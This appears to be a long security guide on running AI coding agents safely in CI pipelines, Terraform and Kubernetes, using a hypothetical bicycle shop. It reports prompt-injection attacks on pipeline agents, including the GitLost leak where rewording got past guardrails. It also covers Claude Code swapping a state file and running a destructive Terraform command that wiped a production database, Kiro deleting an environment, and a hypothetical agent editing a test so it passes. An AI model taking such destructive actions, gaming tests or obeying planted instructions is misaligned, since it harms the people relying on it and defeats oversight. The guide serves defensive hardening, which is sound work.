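Researchers have also found vulnerabilities in the vendors' own tools and repositories. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University disclosed prompt injections that worked against pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the companies paid Guan rewards but published no advisories about these flaws. Later that month, Google issued an advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), announcing stricter rules for which folders Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended and which tools it may use.

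*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that in August, Elad Meged of the security company Novee showed how agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in their default configurations, could leak secrets from the vendors' own repositories. According to an advisory that GitLab reproduces, Anthropic credits Novee with reporting a flaw that could leak data from Claude Code, and has sent the fix to users who receive automatic updates. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions before 2.1.163 as affected, so a team that pins its agent to an older version has to update it manually.

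The census found one attack per 3.3 million items, but many of those items are probably in repositories where no agent reads them. The concentration of attacks on a few large companies suggests that the risk is higher for a well-known project with an automatic agent. The census also leaves out visible text and instruction files. Attacks through instruction files worked best in the live tests, and nobody has yet measured how common they are.

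The replay and the live tests agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Four of the five models in the replay resisted planted text in issues and pull requests, as did six of the nine in the live tests. The alarming results in the live tests came mainly from instruction files, which the replay didn't include. A project is therefore much safer if its agent reads only issues, uses a strong model and has few permissions than if its agent loads its instructions from an outsider's branch.

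A single successful attack can still do widespread harm. Wang and colleagues describe how, in early 2026, a prompt injection in an issue helped an attacker compromise Cline's release process and publish an unauthorised package. Everyone who installs a package from a compromised release process is exposed, including people who have never used an agent.

For the frame-size calculator, the shop can stop storing the checkout credential even if it expects no attacks, since its reviews were no worse without it in the tests. An author filter would have little downside in the shop's main repository, where only employees contribute. On the public calculator, the same filter would stop outsiders from getting automatic reviews, so the shop has to weigh the value of those reviews against the risk of attacks that its other defences don't stop.

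## Running a pipeline agent without secrets or write access

GitHub Agentic Workflows gives the job that runs the agent very little access from the start, rather than removing access from a job that had too much, as the defences tested on review agents do. A separate job makes any changes. Teams use the product for recurring tasks, such as sorting new issues or investigating failed tests, and can choose Copilot, Claude or Codex as the agent. It has been in public preview since 11 June 2026, according to GitHub (2026).

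According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the intended ones. On an ordinary runner, where all steps share one trust domain, such an agent could take the job's credentials and send them anywhere.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose the bicycle shop wants an agent to look into failed tests every night and propose fixes. A developer writes a Markdown file with settings at the top and instructions for the agent below. The settings specify when the workflow runs, which tools and internet addresses the agent may use, and what kinds of change it may propose.

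A compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions workflow. It checks the settings and pins every action to an exact commit, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains. In strict mode, the default, it rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permissions. The compiler also records a fingerprint of the settings, which the workflow checks before it runs. Someone who controls the repository can still rewrite the whole workflow, so GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also recommends branch protection and code review.

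When an issue or comment triggers the workflow, an early job checks whether its author is allowed to trigger it, and another cleans the text by removing links to sites that aren't on an allowlist and turning HTML comments into ordinary text. A planted instruction can survive this cleaning, so the rest of the design has to work even when the model follows it.

The agent runs in its own container, a closed-off environment on the runner, with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall limits the agent's web traffic to addresses on the workflow's list.

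The agent's harness has to send prompts to a model provider, which normally requires a key. Here the harness can send them through a proxy that runs in another container and adds the key. The agent never receives the key, so it can't leak it if misled, but it can still use the model. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish the harness's requests from those of other code in the agent's container, so a planted instruction could still increase the shop's bill.

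Tool calls go to a gateway, which starts each MCP server in its own container and holds the credentials those servers need. The gateway blocks any tool that isn't on the workflow's list. It also filters what the agent reads. In a public repository, the agent by default sees only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. The team can let maintainers admit a stranger's issue by adding a label, according to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group. An agent that sorts strangers' issues needs a looser setting so that it can read them.

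The agent has no tool that changes GitHub directly. When it calls the tool for opening a pull request, a server writes the proposal to a file instead. After the agent stops, its job masks any stored secrets it finds in the output and uploads the file for later jobs.

A second AI agent then checks the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It has no write permission and can only pass or fail them. If it fails them, the run ends without changing anything. By default, the second agent uses the same AI engine as the first, so text that misled one might also mislead the other. A team can add conventional scanners to this job.

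If the proposals pass, a job with write permission runs a fixed series of steps before calling GitHub. It checks each proposal's format, counts the proposals, removes unsafe content and unlisted links, and confirms that the workflow may write to the target repository. These steps are ordinary code, so a persuasive sentence in a proposal has no effect on them.

### Five proposals with a limit of three

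The shop lets its agent open three pull requests per run, although the default is one. One night, five tests fail for unrelated reasons, and the agent proposes a pull request for each. Under the October 2026 working draft of GitHub's specification, none of the five pull requests is opened.

When an agent exceeds the limit for one type of operation, the write job must reject every operation of that type before carrying out any of them. GitHub's reason is that carrying out only some could leave the repository in an inconsistent state, for example if the first pull request relies on a change in the fourth.

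The agent probably won't notice the problem in time to correct it, because under the specification the tool server reports success each time it records a proposal, and the proposals are counted only after the agent has stopped. The error message lists the five titles and includes instructions for raising the limit. The shop could raise it, or instruct the agent to stop at three proposals and leave the rest for the next night.

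Because each type is counted separately, the five pull requests don't use up the agent's allowance of comments. But rejecting everything when the agent exceeds a limit means that an outsider can make the shop lose that run's legitimate pull requests by tricking the agent into proposing one too many.

If the agent had proposed only three, the write job would have applied each set of changes to a new branch and opened a draft pull request. The agent can't override the draft setting. By default, a pull request may change at most 100 files. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the job also refuses changes to protected files, including lists of software dependencies, agents' instruction files, the code-owner file and everything in the workflows folder. An agent that follows a planted instruction therefore can't normally propose new instructions for the next agent, though teams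 can relax this rule.

### The three layers

GitHub groups these parts into three layers. Each should limit the damage from failures in the layers above it:

| Layer | What it does | What it should still protect | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (top) | Divides the run into stages and checks what passes between them | If an attacker controls the agent, the damage stays within the agent's stage and the proposals it hands on | A missing check or a stage that allows too much |
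| Configuration (middle) | Decides which parts run, how they connect and which tokens each receives | If a later check misses something, the tokens still limit what any part can do | Wrong settings or a token with too many permissions |
| Substrate (bottom) | Separates the containers and controls their network traffic | If the agent runs any code it likes in its container, it still can't reach the others' memory or open new connections | A flaw in the firewall, gateway, container software, operating system or hardware |

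The upper layers of protection mostly depend on the lower ones. GitHub acknowledges that if an attacker breaks out of the agent's container, the upper layers' guarantees may no longer hold. The planning layer also can't compensate for a badly chosen token. If the shop gives the gateway a token that can read its private payroll repository, the agent may be able to read the payroll, and the later stages will treat that as permitted.

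### What isolation costs

A sealed container containing only the repository would be safer, but an agent that fixes code also needs compilers, interpreters and scripts. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. Installing these tools in the container would duplicate the runner's setup and require the firewall to allow more addresses.

GitHub instead makes the runner's files available to the agent read-only, covers selected folders with empty ones, and confines the agent to the resulting view. The agent can then use the runner's copy of Python, for example. According to GitHub's architecture documentation, however, the runner's home and temporary folders are writable because many coding agents break without that access.

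This arrangement relies on someone knowing what to hide. If a setup step saves a password in a folder that the configuration doesn't cover, the agent may be able to read it. GitHub has already closed one such gap with a security fix that removes all environment variables containing secrets from the agent's container. According to its release notes, a prompt injection could have exposed them in some workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`.

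The design also falls slightly short of GitHub's aim of giving agents "zero access to secrets", because the specification allows the agent to hold a read-only token. The token can't change anything, but anyone who steals one for a private repository can read the code until it expires.

A run costs more than a single agent step would because, according to GitHub, a team pays for the runner time of every job and for the model's work. The second agent adds to both costs.

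As with Copilot's cloud agent, the pipeline doesn't test these pull requests automatically by default. The team can supply another token that starts the tests, but this gives the agent back the indirect reach that the design removed, unless the test job itself has few permissions.

### Harmful changes in allowed pull requests

Suppose one of the failing tests checks that a discount never reduces a bicycle's price below zero. The agent makes it pass by changing the test to accept negative prices. The pull request is small, contains no secret, changes no protected file and is within the limit. The second agent might flag the change, but the fixed checks have no rule against it, so a developer has to notice that the fix is wrong.

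GitHub's specification states that an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. Comments carry the same risk, since an agent that can't merge can still post a misleading review.

Review matters even more when the proposed change is to agents' instructions, because these affect every later run. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes three workflows in the repository for Microsoft's .NET software. One agent looks for failures and files issues, another attempts repairs, and a third assesses their work and proposes edits to their instructions. After maintainers rejected a change to a cryptography test, the third agent proposed that such cases go to the people responsible for that code. A person reviewed the proposal before it took effect.

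### The GitLost leak

An agent can also do harm by publishing what it was allowed to read. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* showed that a stranger's issue could cause an agent in a public repository to reveal the contents of a private one. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The agent read the private repository's introductory file and posted it as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request.

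The workflow could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this isn't the default, and a team has to add a personal access token with access to those repositories. The workflow could also post comments, which were meant for the agent's replies, and the leak went out through them. The agent therefore didn't need a stolen credential or an unauthorised kind of write.

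GitHub Next acknowledges this weakness. Its filter comes from a security model called decentralized information flow control, which gives each agent and each piece of data two sets of tags. Integrity tags record how far to trust something, and secrecy tags record which private sources it came from. An agent may write to a destination only if the destination has all of the agent's secrecy tags (*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination), where *S* is the set of secrecy tags). An agent that has read the shop's payroll carries the payroll tag. A public issue doesn't carry that tag, so the rule would forbid the agent to write there, whatever the text said. But when GitHub Next published its account, the product enforced only the integrity rules and tracked secrecy tags without using them to block writes.

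The October specification also lists leaks from private to public repositories as a threat and describes default restrictions on them. A workflow that turns these restrictions off won't compile in strict mode. This may be a response to GitLost, though the specification doesn't mention it. The default restrictions apply to "private workflows", but Levi's workflow ran in a public repository, so it's unclear whether they would have prevented this leak. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma informed GitHub before publishing, but mentions no specific fix.

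Noma recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and restricting what they can post publicly. For the shop, the simplest protection is to give the agent a token that can't read the payroll repository, because the agent then can't reveal its contents, however a request is worded.

### How teams configure these workflows

GitLost tested one configuration. Khelifi and colleagues studied how teams write these workflows, using 1,248 files from 276 repositories, but did not test the safeguards. Neither shows how well the whole design would withstand a determined attack. The workflow study does show that much depends on the teams that use the product. Among files with at least 120 days of history, 78.2% still received updates in the fourth month, so a team that checks the permissions only once may miss later changes.

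Many teams also depend on someone else's workflow. Of 365 projects, 108 used at least one workflow whose source file was in another repository. A team that borrows a workflow should recheck its settings whenever it adopts a new version.

The researchers labelled the instructions in 288 files and found that only 9.4% addressed prompt injection. This figure understates the protection in place, because it excludes protections in the settings and some safeguards that the compiler adds regardless of the instructions.

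### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's action for running Claude Code in a pipeline keeps secrets from the agent in a different way. The job holds the model key, and the action can keep it from the commands the agent runs. Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool could access sensitive files, and Anthropic blocked that access in version 2.1.128.

Anthropic's approach requires every tool that can read the runner to enforce the same restriction. GitHub's proxy keeps the key in another container, so a flaw in one of the agent's tools is less likely to expose it. But Anthropic's action is simpler to add to an existing job, and GitHub's fix for environment variables shows that separate containers also need careful configuration. Teams that use Claude can also get the stronger separation, because GitHub Agentic Workflows can run Claude as its agent.

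## Infrastructure state files

Many companies use Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, to create and change their servers. Terraform compares the team's configuration files with the state file, its record of the real resources, and makes any needed changes through the cloud provider. An agent that runs Terraform with the wrong state file can delete production systems, as Claude Code did to an online course platform in February 2026.

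### Configuration, state and real resources

Terraform's state file stores each cloud resource's identifier, a copy of its settings and a list of the resources it depends on. Terraform needs that list to delete resources in the right order after they are removed from the configuration. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and marked resources with tags instead, which failed because some resources and providers don't support tags.

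Most work with Terraform uses three commands. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the **plan** command looks up the real resources listed in the state file, compares them with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the two match. It doesn't carry out the changes. The **apply** command makes a plan, asks for confirmation and carries it out. The **destroy** command also asks for confirmation, then deletes every resource in the state file. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* compares this to removing everything from the configuration and running apply.

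Suppose the bicycle shop's configuration describes a server, a database of orders and a storage bucket for product photos, and all three already exist. What Terraform does next depends on the state file it loads:

| Contents of the state file | Plan | Destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Create a server, a database and a bucket | Delete nothing |
| The shop's server, database and bucket | Change nothing | Delete all three |
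| Only a duplicate server, left by an interrupted apply | Create a database and a bucket | Delete the duplicate server |

Terraform looks up only the resources listed in its state file, so with an empty file it plans to create all three. The cloud provider may refuse to create some, for example if a name is taken, but it will create the others and leave the shop with duplicates.

Even with the correct state file, a small edit to the configuration can have a large effect. If someone removes the lines that describe the database, the next plan will propose deleting it. An agent that can edit only the repository can therefore cause the database to be deleted if a pipeline applies the configuration without review.

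Terraform's confirmation prompt doesn't reliably stop an agent. The apply and destroy commands both accept an option that skips it, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* notes that the option applies to deletions too. Terraform also skips the prompt when given a saved plan file, because it treats passing the file as approval.

### Passwords in the state file

By default, Terraform writes the state file as readable text in the folder where it runs. The file describes the whole infrastructure, which helps an agent investigate a fault. The shop's agent used it to find which database the website should connect to. But the file can also contain the database's password. If it does, an agent that opens the file to look up an address also puts the password into its prompt.

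Marking a value as `sensitive` hides it in Terraform's normal screen output. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* warns that Terraform still stores the value in state and plan files, and that two output options print it in plain text. If a pipeline job saves a plan for reviewers, that file needs as much protection as the state file.

Newer features can keep secrets out of these files or encrypt the files, but each leaves something exposed:

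| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitive` label | Normal screen output | The value in state and plan files |
| Ephemeral values, since Terraform 1.10 | State and plan files | The secret while Terraform runs, and in the service that stores it |
| Write-only arguments, since Terraform 1.11 | State and plan files, when Terraform sets a resource's password | A password typed into the configuration |
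| OpenTofu's encryption | Stored state and plan files | The contents, to anyone who can run OpenTofu with the key |

An ephemeral value exists only while Terraform runs. In version 1.10, Terraform could use one to log in to a cloud provider, for example, but not to set the password of a database it managed. Write-only arguments later made that possible. The shop could have Terraform fetch the password from its secrets manager and pass it to the database through a write-only argument. The state file would then hold a version number, such as 1, instead of the password.

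Terraform doesn't keep the password, so it can't detect when someone changes it. HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* explains that the team raises the version number to make Terraform send a new one. The feature works only for settings where the provider's plug-in supports it. It also accepts ordinary text, so a developer can still type the password into the configuration and commit it to the repository. Terraform also keeps a backup of the previous local state file, so a team that switches to write-only arguments should rotate the old password.

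HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* notes that Terraform normally fetches ephemeral values during both plan and apply. A credential that can only make plans may therefore need permission to read a secret such as a database password, and an agent that holds the credential could read the secret too.

OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, has had ephemeral values since December 2025 and can encrypt the whole state file. Encryption helps if someone steals the file or an agent commits it by mistake. But OpenTofu's *State and Plan Encryption* says encryption can't hide secrets from the person who runs OpenTofu, and the same applies to an agent that runs it. The documentation suggests running production plans and applies in a pipeline if more than a few people would otherwise need access. Encryption also doesn't stop someone from loading an older state file, and a team that loses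 the key can no longer read its state.

HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, also encrypts stored state. Customers on the Premium tier can encrypt it with their own key, and doing so creates a second copy of the state with the sensitive values removed. This copy would suit an agent that needs to know how the infrastructure is laid out but doesn't need the passwords.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

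In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the systems behind the DataTalks.Club course platform. He managed the platform with Terraform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Grigorev was moving another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform. He added it to the platform's Terraform setup anyway, so the two could share a private network, which he thought would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

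Grigorev began the work at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026. He had recently changed computers and assumed that the state file was in remote storage, but it was still on the old computer. Claude ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked why Terraform was creating so many, and learned that it had no record of the existing ones. He cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

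Grigorev asked Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from his old computer and pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which Grigorev didn't notice.

The replaced file presumably listed only the duplicates, so running destroy with it would have removed nothing else. The older file listed the course platform. Claude then reported that it couldn't finish the clean-up with the command-line tool and would run destroy, which it called "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it.

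At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the private network, the application cluster, the load balancers and the machine used for remote access. The database's automatic snapshots (copies of its contents at particular times) disappeared too. In his timeline, Grigorev calls the command "auto-approve", which would mean Terraform didn't ask for confirmation.

Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but its staff found one snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Without that snapshot, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost.

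"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform and on backups whose recovery he had never fully tested. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, also quotes his hope that others will learn from his mistakes. Following Claude's advice to separate the projects would probably have saved the platform, but Claude later swapped the state file and ran `destroy` without making clear what the command would delete.

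### Safeguards at each step

Several ordinary safeguards could have interrupted this sequence. An agent with broad cloud permissions could still get around most of them:

| What happened | Safeguard | What a broadly privileged agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The new website joined the platform's setup | Separate state files and cloud accounts | Delete the platform, if its credentials cover both accounts |
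| Terraform found no state file | Remote state | Replace or delete the remote file |
| Claude created duplicates | Read-only credentials for planning | Use another login that allows changes |
| Claude ran destroy with the older state file | Human review of the plan | Run the command without waiting |
| AWS accepted the request to delete the database | Deletion protection | Turn the protection off |
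| The snapshots disappeared | Backups outside Terraform's control | Delete the backups, if its credentials cover them |

**Remote state.** Grigorev has since moved the state file to AWS storage, where he can use it from any computer. If the file had been there from the start, Terraform would have had a record of the platform and would not have duplicated it. Remote storage usually also allows locking, which prevents two Terraform runs from changing the same state at once. Locking wouldn't have helped Grigorev, who had only one run at a time, but it would help the bicycle shop if an agent and a pipeline both tried to apply changes. Terraform has an option that turns locking off.

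If each project had had its own state file, running a destroy in the new website's project would normally have left the platform intact. But the agent also had AWS's command-line tool, which can delete resources without a state file. Giving each project its own AWS account and credentials would limit both tools. Grigorev is considering separate accounts for development and production at AI Shipping Labs.

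If Claude's credential had been read-only, AWS would have refused to create the duplicates or delete the database, whichever tool sent the request. Claude could still have written the configuration and explained the plan. A pipeline could then make the changes after a person approves them, using a credential it obtains temporarily from a secrets manager. Planning still requires access to the state file, so a read-only agent can see any passwords in it.

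**Human review.** Grigorev stopped the first apply because he noticed the list of resources was too long. Terraform can also list what a destroy would delete without deleting anything, and that list would have included the production database. When a colleague has to approve a change, the team can save the plan and later apply exactly that plan. An unsaved plan may be out of date by the time someone runs apply, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again.

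Review is dependable only if the agent can't apply changes by itself. Grigorev no longer lets Claude run Terraform commands or write files in this work. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself, which takes up some of the time the agent would have saved.

Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both AWS and the Terraform configuration. The AWS setting stops any tool from deleting the database until someone turns the protection off. The Terraform setting, `prevent_destroy`, makes Terraform reject a plan that would delete the resource, but it has no effect on other tools. OpenTofu 1.12 lets a team keep this protection on by default and turn it off for development copies.

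Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still remove both protections from the command line. An agent whose clean-up is blocked might remove them to finish the task. A team can prevent this by giving the agent a credential that cannot change the database's protection setting, and by requiring review of configuration changes.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in AWS storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files. Every night, an automated job creates a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to check that it works, and stops the database. The job also deletes the previous day's copy, so one recent database is always ready to start.

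These backups would survive another Terraform destroy, but an agent with full access to the AWS account could delete them directly. A copy in an account that the agent can't use would protect against that. The backups that PocketOS's agent deleted weren't kept separate in this way.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an AWS interruption in mid-December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the interruption lasted 13 hours and the newspaper's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it chose to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been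 two outages related to AI agents, both "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

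The two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Gizmodo notes that the other reported incident didn't affect any customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may be counting different things. Gizmodo also quotes Amazon calling the AI tools' involvement a "coincidence", which implies that an AI tool was in use. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped either an engineer or an agent. It is harder to judge whether an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete it, because Amazon hasn't published its internal report.

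A second dispute, in March, was about outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal documents that at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a run of incidents. According to CNBC, the reference to AI was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages.

Amazon responded that the meeting was routine, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have. It also said AWS wasn't involved and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. If this account is right, limiting the tool's permissions wouldn't have prevented the outage, because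 a person carried out the advice.

### HashiCorp's MCP server

Agents can also use Terraform through HashiCorp's MCP server, which became generally available in June 2026. The server connects to HCP Terraform, which stores customers' state files and runs plan and apply operations for them, or to Terraform Enterprise, which customers host themselves. Both organise infrastructure into workspaces, each with its own state and settings.

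Without a token for one of these services, the server offers only public documentation. When a team supplies a token and leaves the other settings alone, the server makes all its groups of tools available but disables the operations that could do the most immediate damage. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* gives these defaults:

| Operation, if the token permits it | Default |
|---|---|
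| Read workspace settings, variables, plans, logs and state information | On |
| Start a run that applies changes after approval | On |
| Create and change workspaces and variables | On |
| Create teams, add members and grant access | On |
| Approve a run, or start one that approves itself | Off |
| Start a run that destroys infrastructure | Off |
| Delete a workspace, project or team | Off |
| Force open a locked workspace | Off |

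The default therefore allows some changes. For example, an agent could change a variable that the next run uses, and the person who approves the run would have to notice the effect in the plan. A team can avoid this by listing the individual tools that the server may offer.

A single setting, `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS`, enables the Terraform MCP server's disabled operations. *Terraform MCP server GA* (Mikhalev, 2026) points out that an agent can then apply changes to production without anyone approving them. Mikhalev tested the server and recommends that almost every team use only its documentation and private-registry tools for now. HCP Terraform's audit trail records who started and approved each run, but a company has to keep its own record of who decided to let an agent apply changes.

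In its announcement *Terraform MCP server is now generally available*, HashiCorp promises that AI assistants don't receive credentials or sensitive data. However, the server's tool reference lists tools that return variables and state information, and it doesn't explain how the server removes secrets from their output. Before connecting a production workspace, a team could use a dummy password to check whether the assistant receives secrets.

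The token sets a firmer limit than the server's settings, because anyone who can restart a local server can change its settings. HashiCorp also hosts a version of the server, currently in beta, that uses the customer's token and can do only what the token allows, according to HashiCorp's *Security model for Terraform MCP server*.

None of these settings affect Terraform commands that an agent runs in its own shell. Claude ran Terraform directly on Grigorev's computer with his AWS login, so HashiCorp's default ban on destroy runs would not have stopped it.

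## Cluster APIs

Terraform can create the machines in a cluster, and Kubernetes then runs programs on them. A team records what should be running, such as two copies of the bicycle shop's checkout service, and Kubernetes keeps the cluster matching that record. Permissions on the cluster API apply to every tool that uses the same login, but they don't stop an agent from deleting the underlying machines through Terraform.

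### How a change reaches the cluster

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each holding one or more containers. A record called a Deployment specifies which version of a program to run and how many pods it should have. Namespaces divide the cluster into named areas, and the shop might keep its website in one called "shop".

Suppose an agent asks for four copies of checkout instead of two before a sale. The Kubernetes documentation describes four steps:

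1. **Authentication.** The API server checks the agent's credential and attaches a username to the request. If it can't identify the sender, it rejects the request.
2. **Authorization.** The server checks whether that user may perform this action on this object.
3. **Admission.** Further checks read the proposed content and can modify it or reject the request. Requests that only read data skip this step.
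4. **Storage.** The server validates the new record and saves it in the cluster's database.

Programs called controllers then act on the record. One of them finds two checkout pods where the record specifies four, and creates two more. The server replies without waiting for this, so an agent that receives a successful reply still has to check that the new pods work.

Kubernetes' *Authorization* explains that authorization does not check most of a request's content. A permission that lets the agent run four copies of the checkout service therefore also lets it set the number to zero, which would take the checkout offline. A rule that distinguishes the two requests has to run at the admission step.

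### How agents log in

An agent on a developer's machine can usually use the developer's saved cluster login. That login may grant far more access than the task needs. Members of the built-in group `system:masters`, for example, have unrestricted access that an administrator can't reduce by removing their roles.

A Kubernetes service account identifies a program rather than a person. A new account can do almost nothing until someone grants it permissions. If an agent runs in a pod, Kubernetes automatically gives it a token for the pod's service account unless the team turns this off. If the team doesn't choose an account for a pod, the pod uses the namespace's default account. Any permission the team adds to the default account for an agent therefore also applies to every other pod that uses that account.

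Since Kubernetes 1.22, pods have received short-lived tokens that rotate automatically. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the API server also checks that the pod still exists, so deleting an agent's pod invalidates its token. An agent outside the cluster can use a short-lived token too. Teams can still create tokens that never expire, but the Kubernetes project advises against it because anyone who obtains one can keep using it.

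An MCP server for Kubernetes also needs one of these logins. Archestra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Kubernetes and OpenShift* describes a server that looks for a login in the usual places if nobody specifies one. A developer who installs it with the default settings will probably give the agent their own access.

### Two roles for the shop's agent

Most teams set permissions through role-based access control. A Role lists the actions allowed on each type of object in one namespace, and a RoleBinding grants that Role to an account. ClusterRoles and ClusterRoleBindings can grant permissions across the whole cluster.

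Kubernetes RBAC has no rules that deny an action, so roles can only add permissions, according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*. Adding a narrow role to a developer's account therefore doesn't restrict an agent that uses that account. To restrict the agent, the organization has to give it its own service account.

The shop could create one account for investigating faults and another for releasing new versions of checkout, with these permissions in the "shop" namespace:

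| Permission | Diagnosis | Deployment | What the agent can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read pods, Deployments and events | Yes | Yes | See that checkout keeps restarting |
| Read pod logs | Yes | Yes | Find the failed database login |
| Read ConfigMaps, which hold ordinary settings | Yes | No | Find an outdated setting |
| Edit the checkout Deployment | No | Yes | Release a version or return to an old one |
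| Read Secrets, which hold passwords and keys | No | Not directly | Check whether a stored password is correct |
| Run commands inside a container | No | No | Test the database connection from the website's own environment |
| Create or delete Deployments | No | No | Add a new service or remove an old one |

The diagnosis account would have been enough for the agent that investigated the failed release in the shop's cluster. Without permission to run commands in a container, the agent might sometimes have to ask a developer to test a connection. That seems acceptable, since a command run in the checkout container can use any password checkout has.

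The Deployment permission can apply to a single named object, so the agent can't edit the search service by mistake. Kubernetes can't restrict create permissions by name, because a new object's name may not be available when Kubernetes checks the permission.

But an agent that can edit even one Deployment can indirectly use other Secrets and service accounts in the same namespace, because a Deployment specifies which Secrets its pods receive and which service account they run under. This is why the table says "not directly". Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust. The shop could keep its payroll program, with its passwords and service account, in another namespace. If the agent only needs to change the number of copies, the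 shop can grant it permission only for that.

Kubernetes also comes with ready-made roles. The "view" role gives read access to most objects in a namespace but excludes Secrets, and would be a simple choice for diagnosis. The "edit" role lets an agent access Secrets and run pods under any service account in the namespace. A team might choose "edit" because "admin" sounds excessive, without realising how much it allows.

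Administrators can use `kubectl auth can-i` to check whether the API server allows an account to perform an action. For the diagnosis account, the shop should confirm that the command returns "no" for reading Secrets and editing Deployments, and "yes" for reading logs.

### Permissions to withhold

The official guidance names several permissions that give an account more power than their names suggest. A typical coding agent needs few of them:

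| Permission to withhold | Reason |
|---|---|
| List or watch Secrets | The reply includes the Secrets' contents |
| Create pods or other workloads | The new pods can use the namespace's Secrets, stored files and service accounts |
| Create persistent volumes | They can expose files on the underlying machine |
| Read the `nodes/proxy` resource | It isn't read-only, and its use bypasses audit logs and admission checks |
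| `escalate`, `bind` or `impersonate` | Each can give the account powers that nobody granted it directly |
| Issue service account tokens, or create and approve login certificates | They can provide another account's access |
| Change admission webhooks | These outside checks can read, and sometimes alter, what others submit |
| Modify namespaces | Some security rules depend on a namespace's labels |
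| Any permission with a wildcard | It also covers types of object that don't exist yet |

The rule for Secrets limits ordinary diagnosis because Kubernetes, unlike the shop's secrets manager, can't let an agent list the names of Secrets without also giving it access to their values. The agent can instead read the Deployment to see which Secret name the program expects, and a person can check whether that Secret exists.

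A role with only "get" permissions can still be harmful, as the entry for `nodes/proxy` shows. Kubernetes has some built-in protection against agents that try to widen their own access. An account normally can't create a role with permissions it doesn't already have, or grant itself such a role. The `escalate` and `bind` permissions remove that protection.

### Secrets, settings and logs

A Kubernetes Secret stores its value in base64, a way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols. The word "bicycle" becomes "YmljeWNsZQ==". Anyone can decode it without a key, so base64 gives no more confidentiality than plain text, as Kubernetes warns in its advice on Secrets. A developer who commits a file containing an encoded password exposes it to everyone who can read the repository.

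By default, Kubernetes also stores Secrets unencrypted in its database, etcd. Administrators can turn on encryption at rest, which protects them if someone obtains a copy of the database or its disk. An agent with permission to read Secrets can still read them, because the API server decrypts them before replying.

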